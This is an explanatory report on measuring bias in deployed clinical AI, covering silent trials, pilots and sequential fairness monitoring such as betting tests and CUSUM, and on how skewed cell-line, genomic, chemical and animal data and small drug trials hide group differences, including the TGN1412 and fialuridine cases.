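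A model's results in a silent trial can differ sharply from its results on stored records. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in earlier tests to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing, but no infant's care depended on these predictions. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

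A silent trial can also expose a bias that doesn't show up in tests on stored records. Suppose one clinic, which mainly serves a minority group, sends its blood results a day late. The stored records contain the results, so the model seems to work for everyone. In the silent trial, the model has to predict before the results arrive, so it misses more patients from that clinic.

A silent trial mainly requires technical work and collecting outcomes, and it delays a model that might help people. The delay can be long if the team wants to compare groups. In the earlier example of a rare condition, comparing recall for a group that made up a tenth of the population required about 86,400 people. A hospital that screens 5,000 people a month would need more than 17 months to reach that number.

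The team should decide before the trial what result would stop the rollout. For example, it could require a minimum recall for every group, such as 0.80. If the model finds 65 of 100 ill people in group B, the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.74, so the team should stop. If it finds 85 of 100, the interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.92, so the team should collect more cases before going on. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also recommends that developers test the model on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before the next stage.

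### Pilots

Staff never see the model's outputs during a silent trial, so the trial can't show how they will respond to them. A pilot can reveal unequal responses, like those of the Kentucky judges. For example, a model might correctly flag 100 patients in each of two groups, but nurses might act on 90 of the flags in group A and only 60 in group B.

Pilots can also reveal effects that nobody planned to measure. A trade-press summary, *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, describes a hospital model that warns staff when a patient may deteriorate. Its recall was similar across social groups, though it gave more false alarms among the oldest patients. After the hospital introduced the model, staff recorded much more often whether homeless patients wanted resuscitation. The researchers compared patients from before and after the introduction, so something else in the hospital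 could have caused the improvement.

A pilot gives clearer evidence if some wards or offices keep the old procedure while others start the new one. The team can choose at random which ones start first. Running two procedures costs money. The people in the pilot also bear the risk of harm, so the criteria for stopping the pilot should cover decisions and outcomes as well as the model's errors. For example, the team could stop if staff ignore correct flags much more often for one group than for others, or if it can't obtain outcome data for one group.

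Someone also needs the authority and the technical means to withdraw the model. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software that makes withdrawal routine. The software continuously recalculates fairness measures, and if one crosses its limit, the model goes back to silent testing. If the problem persists, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

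### How often hospitals check groups

*STEP* cites a recent review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, but more trials do not necessarily mean more checks for bias. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies of AI in emergency departments. Of the 20 that contributed evidence on real-world evaluation, eight tested the system live or on new patients, and seven used only stored records. The reviewers found insufficient efforts to reduce inequity and weak plans for monitoring later changes.

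Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey of US hospitals in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Among hospitals with predictive models, 56.9% said they had assessed them for bias in 2024, up from 45% in 2023. In 2024, 58.1% said they evaluated and monitored models after introducing them. These answers don't show how thorough the checks were.

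Hospitals have little practical evidence on how to monitor clinical AI well. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* gathered 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, a third were simulations, and only one was a guideline. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* recommends better reporting of radiology products' results by age, sex and ethnicity, so that researchers can combine studies to look for bias.

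### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Monitoring is harder than a single audit partly because testing the same groups every month increases the risk of a false alarm, just as comparing many groups at once does. The table shows the probability of at least one false alarm when a model treats both groups equally and each test uses the 5% significance level.

| Number of tests | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
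|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each test uses only new data | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| Each test uses all data so far | 5% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

When each test uses all the data collected so far, the tests overlap, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still approaches 100% if the analyst never stops testing. A Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but a monitoring programme may have no planned end.

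Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that allows an analyst to look after every case. They imagine a gambler who bets that the model is unfair. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. In each round, the analyst draws one person from each group, and the gambler's wealth changes by the rule

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(a − b))

where a is 1 if the model flags the person from group A and 0 if not, and b is the same for group B. The stake λ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a formula sets it from earlier rounds only.

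If the model flags both groups at the same rate, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, whatever the stake. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can raise an alarm at 20 and the risk of a false alarm will be at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Suppose instead that the model flags 30% of group A and 20% of group B, and hold the stake at 0.25 for simplicity. In 100 typical rounds, the model flags only the person from group A 24 times and only the person from group B 14 times. The wealth grows to

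1.25²⁴ × 0.75¹⁴ ≈ 3.8

and it reaches 20 after about 226 rounds. The analyst can compare false positive rates in the same way by drawing only people who turned out not to have the condition.

Given enough cases, the test will detect any constant gap, however small. An organisation that tolerates a gap of 2 points should therefore use the version from Chugg and colleagues that tests for gaps above a chosen limit.

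An analyst may prefer a running estimate of the gap to an alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error bound for such estimates. A pointwise bound has, say, a 95% probability of holding at any one moment, so over many months some of the bounds will probably be wrong. A uniform bound has a 95% probability of holding at every moment at once, so it is wider, but someone who watches continuously can rely on it. Even a uniform bound can't predict the future by itself. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an observer can easily monitor fairness over a finite series of outcomes, but not over an endless one without assumptions about how conditions will change.

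### Adding up small gaps

A simple alarm might fire whenever the monthly gap between groups reaches 6 percentage points. It would ignore a gap of 5 points that lasted for years. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches persistent gaps by carrying the excess from one month to the next:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − target − k)

Here x_t is the gap in month t, the target is the gap the organisation accepts, and k is an allowance for noise. The sum S_t starts at zero and can't fall below it. The alarm fires when S_t exceeds a limit, h. The table uses a target of 2 points, k = 1 and h = 5.

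| Month | Gap (steady) | S | Gap (one bad month) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 6, alarm | 2 | 1 |

The steady gap of 5 points adds 2 to the sum each month and triggers the alarm in the third month, though no single month reaches 6. The single bad month doesn't trigger the alarm, because the sum falls back once the gap returns to normal.

Measured gaps vary by chance, so even a good setting produces some false alarms. Suppose the true gap stays at the accepted 2 points and the monthly measurement errors are normally distributed. With a standard error of 2 points, the monitor above would give a false alarm about once every 69 months on average. With a standard error of 4 points, it would give one about every nine months. For false positive rates near 10%, a standard error of 2 points requires about 450 healthy people per group each month,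 and one of 4 points requires about 110. A small clinic would need a higher h and would take longer to detect a real problem.

*KAISEN* (2026) applies this method to gaps between patient groups and reports both the average time to a false alarm and the delay before a true one. The paper calls the work an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

### A test on eight evaluations

Narla tested a CUSUM on models corrected with the tool that sets a separate threshold for each group. The eight evaluations covered reoffending, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, a collection of benchmark data, health care and school performance. Two of them used the same law-school data, so the eight drew on seven independent sources. Each evaluation included two or three models, for a total of 21 to monitor.

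The monitor tracked the gap in the share of people each model selected. It used a target of 10 points, a k of 1 and an h of 10. In the simulation, each corrected model's gap drifted 60% of the way back to its original size after the model went into use.

Nine models set off the alarm within two steps of deployment because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. In one income model, the gap fell from 29.0 to 19.3 points, which an audit comparing only before and after would record as an improvement. But the monitor added 8.3 points at each step and passed its limit at the second.

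Five models started below 10 points and set off the alarm seven or eight steps into the drift. The other seven never set it off. One of these, a model of school performance, drifted from 1 point to about 13, but the excess was too small to add up to 10 before the simulation ended.

Very small groups caused some of the early alarms. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the monitor gave their results the same weight as those of larger groups. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap in one of the nine models fell to 7.8 points, below the target.

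The gaps in the consumer loan models stayed small, so the monitor never raised an alert. But in one of the models, the correction had raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% at every income level, twice the real default rate. A team that monitors only the gap would miss a harm that affects every group, so it should also track each group's rate.

All the drift in the study was artificial. The results describe how the monitor reacts, not how often real models become biased.

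### Auditing a model that keeps changing

A full audit can take several months, and owners often update models in use, so the audited model may have been replaced before the audit ends. One earlier method allowed an update only if the new model gave the same answers on a chosen set of test cases. That set revealed so much about the model that a permitted update could hardly change anything.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) require only that the gap in selection rates stay the same. The owner gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions and describes the class of models it may switch to, such as decision trees of a certain size. The auditor then searches this class for models with the same gap. The auditor finds one such model in a weak audit and all of them in a strong audit, so after a strong audit the owner could switch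 to any model on the list.

Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of audit are possible when the class contains a finite number of models. If the class is flexible enough to fit any pattern in any amount of data, a strong audit is impossible, and a weak one is not always possible.

An approved update can still hurt people. If the old model accepted 60% of men and 50% of women, and the new one accepts 40% and 30%, the gap is 10 points both times, but the new model rejects 20 more of every 100 applicants. An equal gap in selection rates also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. The result applies only to the population sampled, so monitoring remains necessary if the applicants change.

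### Late outcomes and missing groups

All these methods need data, which live systems often supply late or not at all. If borrowers take two years to default, a CUSUM that needs three months of results will raise its alarm more than two years after the bias begins. *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials should measure an earlier outcome that correlates with the important one. A lender could use payments missed in the first 90 days. These are only a proxy for default, so the team should use older loans to check that early missed payments predict default equally well in each group.

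For small groups, the analyst can update the sum after a fixed number of cases instead of every month. Updating every 450 cases keeps the noise constant, but a group with 30 cases a month would get its first result after 15 months.

Missing group data can create a false trend in a model's measured error rate. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 healthy people in group B. At first, a random 80% of patients state their ethnicity, so the measured false positive rate is about 10%. Later, staff start asking at follow-up appointments, which most flagged patients attend. The records now include the ethnicity of 95 of the 100 flagged patients and 450 of the 900 others. The measured rate rises to 95/545, or 17%, although the model has not changed. The analyst should therefore also monitor the share of missing answers, separately for flagged and unflagged people.

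### When treatment changes the outcome

A successful model can appear to get worse because doctors act on its warnings. In an invented example, 100 patients in each group would deteriorate without treatment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and treatment prevents deterioration | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and deteriorate anyway | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged, and deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Measured recall | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |

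In each group, the model flagged 80 of the 100 patients at risk, so its true recall is 80%. Recall calculated from the records is lower and makes the model appear to fail group A, whose patients benefited more. If developers retrained the model on these records, it could learn to classify patients whom treatment saved as not at risk.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2025 study in which monitoring that allowed for this feedback avoided harmful retraining. To do this, a hospital has to record which treatment followed each flag. Results from the silent trial also help as a comparison, because no doctor had acted on the predictions. Randomly withholding some warnings would give the clearest answer, but it is hard to justify when the warnings could save lives.

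### Random checks of unflagged cases

Random checks of unflagged people can break the cycle of selective labels described earlier. They also let an organisation estimate how many cases the model missed, and therefore its recall. Suppose a model leaves 10,000 people unflagged in each group, and staff examine a random 200 from each, or 2%. Each case they find represents about 50 missed cases in that group.

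| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who have the condition | 800 | 600 |
| Cases found among 200 unflagged people | 4 | 12 |
| Estimated missed cases | 200 | 600 |
| Estimated recall | 80% | 50% |

The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of about 61% to 94% for group A and 37% to 66% for group B. The organisation can improve them without examining many more people by checking a larger share of those most likely to have the condition. It might check 10% of people who scored just below the threshold and 1% of the rest, then count each case in the first set as 10 and each in the second as 100. Chugg and colleagues' test accepts data sampled this way as long as the analyst knows each person's chance of selection. Everyone should have some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out the kinds of people who have none.

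How acceptable these checks are depends on what they involve. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes a programme in which consultants read images a second time and the team tracked returning patients to find cases the software had missed. A second reading takes up a doctor's time but doesn't burden the patient, whereas a home visit burdens a welfare applicant.

### Complaints and incident reports

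Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats users' reports as a source of evidence alongside internal tests and outside audits, because users meet failures in everyday situations that a controlled test may not reproduce. A single report of a wrongful arrest or a dangerous dose can justify stopping a system while someone investigates.

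Reports are much weaker evidence about bias. Like rejected job applicants in New York, patients whose illness a model missed may never learn that a model was involved. The number of reports also depends on who complains. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors in group A and 2,000 in group B, and 3% of those affected in group A complain but only 0.5% in group B do. The database will then contain 30 reports from group A and 10 from group B, so group B will appear to have a third as many errors as group A when it actually has twice as many.

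Medical-device reports have the same weakness. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. A pulse oximeter that reads a few points too high gives staff no obvious sign of a malfunction, so they may have nothing to report. Even if they reported the error, a single report could not show that it is more common in one group.

Staff also need to know where to send a report. In the survey that Huang and colleagues analysed, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their predictive models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

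Rules built around serious incidents can overlook this kind of harm. Raman and colleagues criticise the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI for prioritising "serious incidents and malfunctions" over the combined effect of many biased outputs. An organisation can use its reports to choose what to measure. If several patients from one clinic complain about missed diagnoses, the hospital can check a random sample of that clinic's unflagged cases to estimate the rate of missed diagnoses, which it can't calculate from the complaints alone. Drug regulators have long had to do something similar, because reports of side effects rarely come with a count of everyone who took the medicine.

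## How skewed data pass unnoticed into a drug candidate

Side-effect reports arrive only after people have taken a drug. By then its developers have spent years using data from particular people, animals and chemicals to make choices, from the drug's target to the first human dose. As with medical records, a second test on the same kind of material will miss whatever the first one missed.

### Whose cells and genes

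Much of the search for cancer targets uses cell lines, each descended from one patient's tumour and able to keep growing in the laboratory. In *Germline variation contributes to false negatives in CRISPR-based experiments with varying burden* (2024), Misek, Fultineer and colleagues inferred the ancestry of 994 cancer cell lines from their DNA, assigning a line to an ancestry group if more than 80% of its DNA came from that ancestry.

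| Main ancestry | Cell lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| European | 607 | 61% |
| East Asian | 300 | 30% |
| African | 41 | 4% |
| South Asian | 4 | 0.4% |
| American (mostly Latin American) | 0 | 0% |
| Mixed | 42 | 4% |

Genetic references have a similar gap. Researchers usually design experiments around a reference genome, a standard human sequence. Any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA, but until recently, reference genomes captured little of the variation in the remaining 0.1%. This matters most for people of recent African descent, who are more genetically diverse than people from any other continent.

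Genotyping arrays can also miss variants, because they detect only those on a preset list. Whole-genome sequencing of 297 of the cell lines showed that the arrays had missed 25% to 30% of all the variants. They missed the most in lines of African ancestry, so a researcher who used arrays to look for a problem would underestimate it in the group it affected most.

### How an inherited variant hides a gene

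CRISPR is a gene-editing method in which an enzyme, Cas9, cuts DNA wherever the sequence matches a short guide molecule. To find the genes a tumour needs, researchers add guides for nearly every gene to a large batch of tumour cells and see which guides become rarer as the cells multiply. If cells die when Cas9 cuts a gene, the tumour depends on that gene, and its protein is a possible drug target.

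The guide has to match a stretch of 20 DNA letters. If the patient inherited a different letter there, the guide may not bind, in which case Cas9 leaves the gene intact. The cells survive, so the tumour appears not to need the gene. Misek and colleagues found that a mismatch next to the site where Cas9 attaches had a strong effect, while one at the far end had no detectable effect.

Variants weaken an estimated 1.2% to 2.5% of guides. The upper figure comes from Avana, a widely used set of guides. For 4.4% of its guides, at least ten cell lines had a variant in the target sequence, and the variant measurably changed the result for 56% of those guides.

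The researchers compared ancestries by checking a million randomly chosen guides against the genomes of 4,120 people in gnomAD, a public database. Variants affected 2.17% of the guides in people of African descent and 1.78% in everyone else. In seven real guide libraries, the rate was 1.2 to 1.7 times as high for people of African descent as for everyone else. Two of these libraries had fewer mismatches overall because their designers had avoided known variants, but the gap between groups remained.

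### Why several guides per gene help

Most libraries have several guides for each gene, so one failed guide rarely hides a gene completely. On the usual scale, a score of 0 means that the cells don't need the gene, and −1 is typical of a gene that all cells need. The table shows the score of such a gene if the analyst simply averages its guides, though real scoring methods are more complicated.

| Guides that fail | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
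|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 4 guides per gene | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Score with 8 guides per gene | −1 | −0.88 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

If guides failed independently at the rates in the gnomAD test, at least one of a gene's four guides would fail for 8.4% of genes in a person of African descent and 6.9% in anyone else. All four would fail for fewer than one gene in a million. But failures are not fully independent, because variants can be inherited together.

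In the Avana library, 89% of genes had at least one guide that mismatched at least one of the cell lines. For 1,112 genes, all four guides mismatched at least one line, though not necessarily the same one. Each person in the gnomAD data had variants affecting guides for 10 to 36 well-established cancer genes. These genes include EGFR, the target of several lung cancer drugs.

### Forty-nine apparent differences

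Misek and colleagues also searched for genes that tumours from one ancestry group depend on more than tumours from other groups do. They compared 16,384 genes in the 611 cell lines that had both ancestry and CRISPR data, and found 49 apparent differences.

Thirty of the 49 genes were barely active in most of the lines, which was suspicious because a cell is unlikely to depend on a gene it hardly uses. The researchers traced 12 of the differences to variants in the guides' target sequences, or to variants that people usually inherit along with them. When they corrected the data and repeated the search, they found 33 differences instead of 49. The paper's abstract attributes most of the apparent differences to artefacts, but these counts suggest that a quarter to a third were artefacts. The remaining 33 still need confirmation, because only about 26 lines had African ancestry at a typical gene.

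Because of this artefact, a model trained on the uncorrected data might wrongly learn that tumours with a certain inherited variant don't need a certain gene. A test on other cell lines would seem to confirm this, because the same guide would also have failed in the lines with that variant. The developer could expose the mistake by testing the model against an experiment that used different guides for the gene, since the variant would rarely affect those guides.

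### Three remedies, and the need for more cells

The first remedy is to recalculate the scores, ignoring a mismatched guide only in the cell lines where it doesn't match. The Cancer Dependency Map, the public database behind the study, adopted this correction in 2022. It changed the scores of 2,223 genes, nearly always by a small amount. But it discards more guides in cell lines of African ancestry, the group for which there was already the least evidence.

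The second remedy is to design better guides. The researchers used a computer to design a library that avoids common variants and rejects guides that would fail much more often in people of African descent. The mismatch rate fell to 0.23% in both groups. In a related test, avoiding common variants lowered the guides' predicted quality by only 1% to 2%. The third remedy is a website, Ancestry Garden, where researchers can check their guides before an experiment. It is most useful to laboratories that study a gene with only one or two guides.

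These remedies make the existing cell lines more informative but don't add new ones. Triple-negative breast cancer is more common in women of sub-Saharan African ancestry than in women of European ancestry, but *In Vitro Models of Triple-Negative Breast Cancer of Sub-Saharan African Ancestry* (Pinto, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) could compare only four cell lines from the first group with 12 from the second. It found that the African-ancestry lines depended more on BLM, a DNA-repair gene (−0.50 against −0.17), and appeared more sensitive to pevonedistat, an experimental cancer drug.

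A failed guide in the African-ancestry lines would have made BLM look less important there, so it can't explain this result. The small number of lines is a bigger concern. When the researchers left out one African-ancestry line at a time, the BLM difference lost statistical significance in three of four cases.

Testing more diverse cell lines would therefore be a useful early check, but adding one or two from each ancestry would not be enough to separate the effect of ancestry from differences between individual tumours. Laboratories have also often got very different results for the same drugs on the same cell lines, even when they followed the same protocol, according to *Data-centric challenges with the application and adoption of artificial intelligence* (Ghislat, Hernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2024). If one laboratory tested most of the African-ancestry lines, differences caused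 by how it ran the tests could be mistaken for an effect of ancestry.

### Male mice and cells without a Y chromosome

Drug developers also use gene-expression data, which show how active each gene is, to study how a drug works and what side effects it might have. Public databases hold hundreds of thousands of these samples, but most have no record of the donor's sex. In one large set of human data, 71% of samples lacked this information.

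In *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*, Flynn, Chang and Altman (2021) trained a model to infer missing sex labels from the activity of genes on the X and Y chromosomes. The model agreed with about 93% of the recorded labels it was checked against. They applied it to 450,371 human and 245,107 mouse samples. The human samples were 52.1% female, and the mouse samples were 62.5% male.

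Of the human studies, 26% used only female samples and 19% only male ones, although the human total looks balanced. Studies of cancer drugs in humans were more likely than others to be all female, and studies of nervous-system drugs in mice were more likely to be all male. A model trained on all-male mouse studies could predict the results for other mice in those studies very well, but this would not measure its accuracy for females.

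Sex labels let a developer find such gaps before training, but they need checking too. In about half of the mixed-sex human studies that the researchers could assess, at least one sample's recorded sex was almost certainly wrong. Sex is even harder to establish in cell lines, where 38% of samples from male donors' lines looked female, largely because cells often lose their Y chromosome in the laboratory. A developer who balances a panel by the donors' sex may therefore have fewer biologically male cells than the labels suggest. Even correctly labeled cells can't show how a drug acts alongside a living person's hormones.

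### Chemical data without the failures

Once developers have a target, they need a molecule that acts on it, and most molecules don't. Ghislat and colleagues put the usual success rate of laboratory screening at 0.01% to 1%. But researchers publish successes more readily than failures, and GAO reports that data from failed clinical trials are often unavailable too.

Leaving inactive molecules out of published data can make a model look far better than it is. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 molecules and finds 10 active ones, but publishes only those and 10 of the inactive ones. A model correctly flags 90% of active molecules and wrongly flags 10% of inactive ones. On the published data, nine of its 10 flags are correct, a precision of 90%. On all 1,000 molecules, it flags nine active ones and 99 inactive ones, so its precision is about 8%.

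Developers often use decoys, molecules they assume are inactive, in place of real negative results. Ghislat and colleagues cite evidence that training with many decoys reduces false positives, but they consider real negative results more valuable. Cleaning the data can also distort them. One test set came from real laboratory screens, but its creators removed molecules that seemed likely to bind to many proteins. Filters of this kind have wrongly rejected even approved drugs.

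Chemists often make molecules in families, with small changes to a shared core. If a developer divides the data at random, most test molecules will have close relatives in the training set, and the test will mainly measure how well the model handles familiar chemistry. A stricter test holds out whole families, or every molecule above a certain similarity to the training data. A common measure is the Tanimoto similarity:

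similarity = features in both molecules / features in either molecule

*From Algorithms to Assets* (Cai and Liu, 2026) reports that AI predictions of how a molecule fits into a protein become much less accurate when the molecule's similarity to the training data is below 0.50. For example, two molecules with 40 structural features each, 25 of them shared, have a similarity of 25 / (40 + 40 − 25), or 0.45. Another model, which predicts whether a drug and a protein interact, did worse than guessing in strict tests, with an AUC below 0.5.

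Not every model fails in this way. Ghislat and colleagues cite several that predicted well even for proteins unlike any in their training data. Some models can also detect when a molecule is too different from their data for a reliable prediction. One in Cai and Liu's review makes no prediction for a molecule with no close neighbours in its data.

The most convincing check is a laboratory test of the predictions. GAO describes a team that trained models on about 200 active molecules and used them to search 12 million others for activity against a protein linked to heart failure. The team bought 200 of the molecules that the models predicted would be active, and a third of them were. This showed that the models could find active molecules, but not how many they had missed.

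Gaps in chemical data could put one group of patients at a disadvantage, but only indirectly, if laboratories have done little work on the proteins behind diseases that mostly affect that group. Toxicity models carry a more direct risk. GAO describes one that learned to distinguish approved drugs from drugs that failed trials because of toxicity. If the trials enrolled few older women, a drug that mainly harms older women could be labeled "approved" in the training data.

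### TGN1412

In 2006 the German company TeGenero was preparing the first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412, which it hoped would treat autoimmune diseases and a type of blood cancer. The antibody activates T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune response, by binding to CD28, a protein on their surface. In rodents, similar antibodies mainly multiplied the T cells that calm the immune system.

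TeGenero chose macaques for its safety tests because TGN1412 binds to their CD28 protein as strongly as to the human version. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* later reported that the part of CD28 outside the cell was identical in humans and the 25 monkeys tested. According to Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016), the macaques tolerated up to 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. The company set the first human dose at 0.1 mg per kilogram, 500 times lower.

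On 13 March 2006, six healthy men aged 19 to 34 received this dose in London, and two others received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that all six who received the drug developed severe inflammation within 90 minutes and were critically ill within 16 hours, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. Doctors had to amputate fingers and toes, according to *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (Wilkinson, 2006).

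The men's T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, proteins that drive inflammation. Emens, Butterfield and colleagues (2016), in *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, summarize the accepted explanation. The cytokines came from effector memory T cells, which build up in the body's tissues after repeated infections. Laboratory rodents live in such clean conditions that they don't accumulate these cells. In humans the cells carry CD28, but in macaques they lose it as they mature, so TGN1412 could not activate the macaques' cells. Dividing the macaque dose by 500 gave little protection because macaques could not have this reaction even at very high doses.

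The explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, argues that researchers have underestimated the role of Fc receptors, proteins on other cells that bind to the antibody's tail.

The TGN1412 trial revealed a difference between species, not between demographic groups. All six men who received the drug became ill, but the trial provides no evidence that men or young people were at greater risk than anyone else.

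There had been warning signs. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) notes that some cytokines had risen moderately in the monkeys, and that the company's trial documents mentioned the possibility of a dangerous cytokine release. The staff still dosed the volunteers ten minutes apart. At that interval, the last of the eight infusions would start 70 minutes after the first, but the first severe headaches began only about 50 minutes after a dose. Waiting a day between volunteers would probably have limited the harm to one man. An official inquiry later made 22 recommendations for safer first trials in people.

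### Testing on human tissue

TeGenero's drug, TGN1412, had also passed tests on human blood cells. T cells in tissues receive a weak background signal from neighbouring cells, and TGN1412 needs this signal to activate them. T cells lose this signal while they circulate in the blood, so the cells in the blood samples did not react.

Researchers later restored the signal by growing blood cells packed closely together for two days, after which TGN1412 made the cells release cytokines. Emens and colleagues report that a first dose based on this test would have been 200 times lower, at 0.0005 mg per kilogram. The calculation starts from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, instead of the largest dose that seems harmless in animals.

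*TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* describes another test, in which mice carrying human immune cells did react to the drug. Human material helps only if it includes the cells that cause the harm, so the researchers ruled out mice that grow their immune cells from human stem cells. Clean housing would have kept effector memory cells from developing in those mice.

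The blood-cell test also helped bring the drug back. Tyrsin and colleagues, most of whom worked for or advised its new owner, report that a new trial started at a thousandth of the 2006 dose and increased it gradually, staying below the original level. None of the volunteers released inflammatory cytokines.

These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers designed the tests after the disaster and knew which reaction to look for. To learn how well such tests predict harm, researchers would need to run them on many drugs before knowing the drugs' effects in people. The results may also depend on who donated the tissue. A test on cells from a few young, healthy donors could reveal a danger that tests on monkeys don't, but still miss one that mainly affects older people.

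Tests can also be too short. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, seemed safe in mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks at doses a hundred times those given to people. A pilot study gave it to 43 patients for two or four weeks, and initial examinations found no liver damage. In the 13th week of a later trial, a patient's liver began to fail. Five patients died, and two others survived only after liver transplants. When researchers later gave the drug for longer to woodchucks infected with hepatitis B, damage appeared after about 12 weeks, so a longer test in woodchucks before the trial might have revealed the danger.

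### From a skewed experiment to a patient

TGN1412 and fialuridine harmed people. Neither Misek and colleagues nor Flynn and colleagues followed a drug into use, so harm from the gaps they found is plausible but not demonstrated. A faulty guide would affect patients only if it changed a company's choice of target, went unnoticed in later experiments, and led either to a drug that works less well for one group or to no drug for a disease that mainly affects that group. Misek and colleagues think bias in laboratory research may contribute to unequal cancer outcomes, but they describe social and environmental factors as a major cause.

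A simple calculation suggests that the shortage of African-ancestry cell lines could matter more than the faulty guides. Suppose every tumour needs a certain gene, but one of its four guides fails in the African-ancestry lines, which make up 4% of the total. The gene's average score across all lines changes only from −1 to −0.99, so a company would still notice the gene. If only tumours from patients of African ancestry need the gene, the average is −0.04 even with perfect guides, and a company that looked only at averages would miss it.

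Companies could measure part of the problem now by ranking their possible targets with both the original and the corrected scores, then counting how many decisions would change. They would still have to test any resulting drug in people to find out whether it works equally well for different groups.

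## What drug trials reveal, and what they are too small to reveal

Human trials are the first chance to measure whether a drug affects some groups differently from others. They reliably find common effects that appear quickly, but they are often too small or too short to detect rare reactions, delayed reactions or differences between groups.

### The rule of three

Suppose n people take a drug and none of them has a certain reaction. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the risk:

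(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the upper end of the usual trial sizes, and to a group that makes up 4% of the participants. The figures for groups of 4 and 12 people come from the full formula, because the rule is inaccurate for groups that small.

| Phase | People | Upper limit if nobody reacts | People in the 4% group | Upper limit for that group |
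|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 3% | 4 | 53% |
| II | 300 | 1% | 12 | 22% |
| III | 3,000 | 0.1% | 120 | 2.5% |

If a 3,000-person trial includes only 120 people from a particular group, a reaction that affects one in 40 people in that group could go unseen, even if all 120 take the drug. If half take a placebo, only 60 take the drug, and a reaction that affects one in 20 could go unseen.

Doctors may also see a reaction without recognising that the drug caused it. Suppose 2% of people would develop a heart problem during the trial without the drug, and the drug doubles that risk. With 60 people on the drug and 60 on a placebo, there would be about two or three cases in the drug group and one in the placebo group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Phase I trials are best at detecting severe reactions that affect nearly everyone within hours, as TGN1412's did. Fialuridine's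 liver damage took about three months to appear, so a four-week trial could have missed it however many patients it enrolled.

### Comparing a drug's effect between groups

Testing whether a drug works better in men than in women takes far more people than testing whether it works at all. Suppose a trial has N participants, half of them on the drug, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The average outcome in each half has a variance of σ²/(N/2), so the estimated effect, which is the difference between the two averages, has a variance of 4σ²/N.

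If half the participants are women, the estimate for each sex uses only N/2 people, so its variance doubles to 8σ²/N. The variance of the difference between the two estimates is the sum of their variances, 16σ²/N, which is four times that of the overall estimate. The trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a difference between the sexes as large as the overall effect. If 1,000 people give an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect, they give only about a 29% chance of detecting a difference of the same size. An 80% chance of detecting a difference half as large would take 16,000 people.

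Checking each sex separately, as readers sometimes do, does not avoid this problem. Suppose a drug improves a score by 6 points in men and 4 in women, with a standard error of 2.5 points for each. The result is significant in men but not in women, yet the difference between the two effects is 2 points with a standard error of about 3.5, so the trial gives almost no evidence that the sexes differ.

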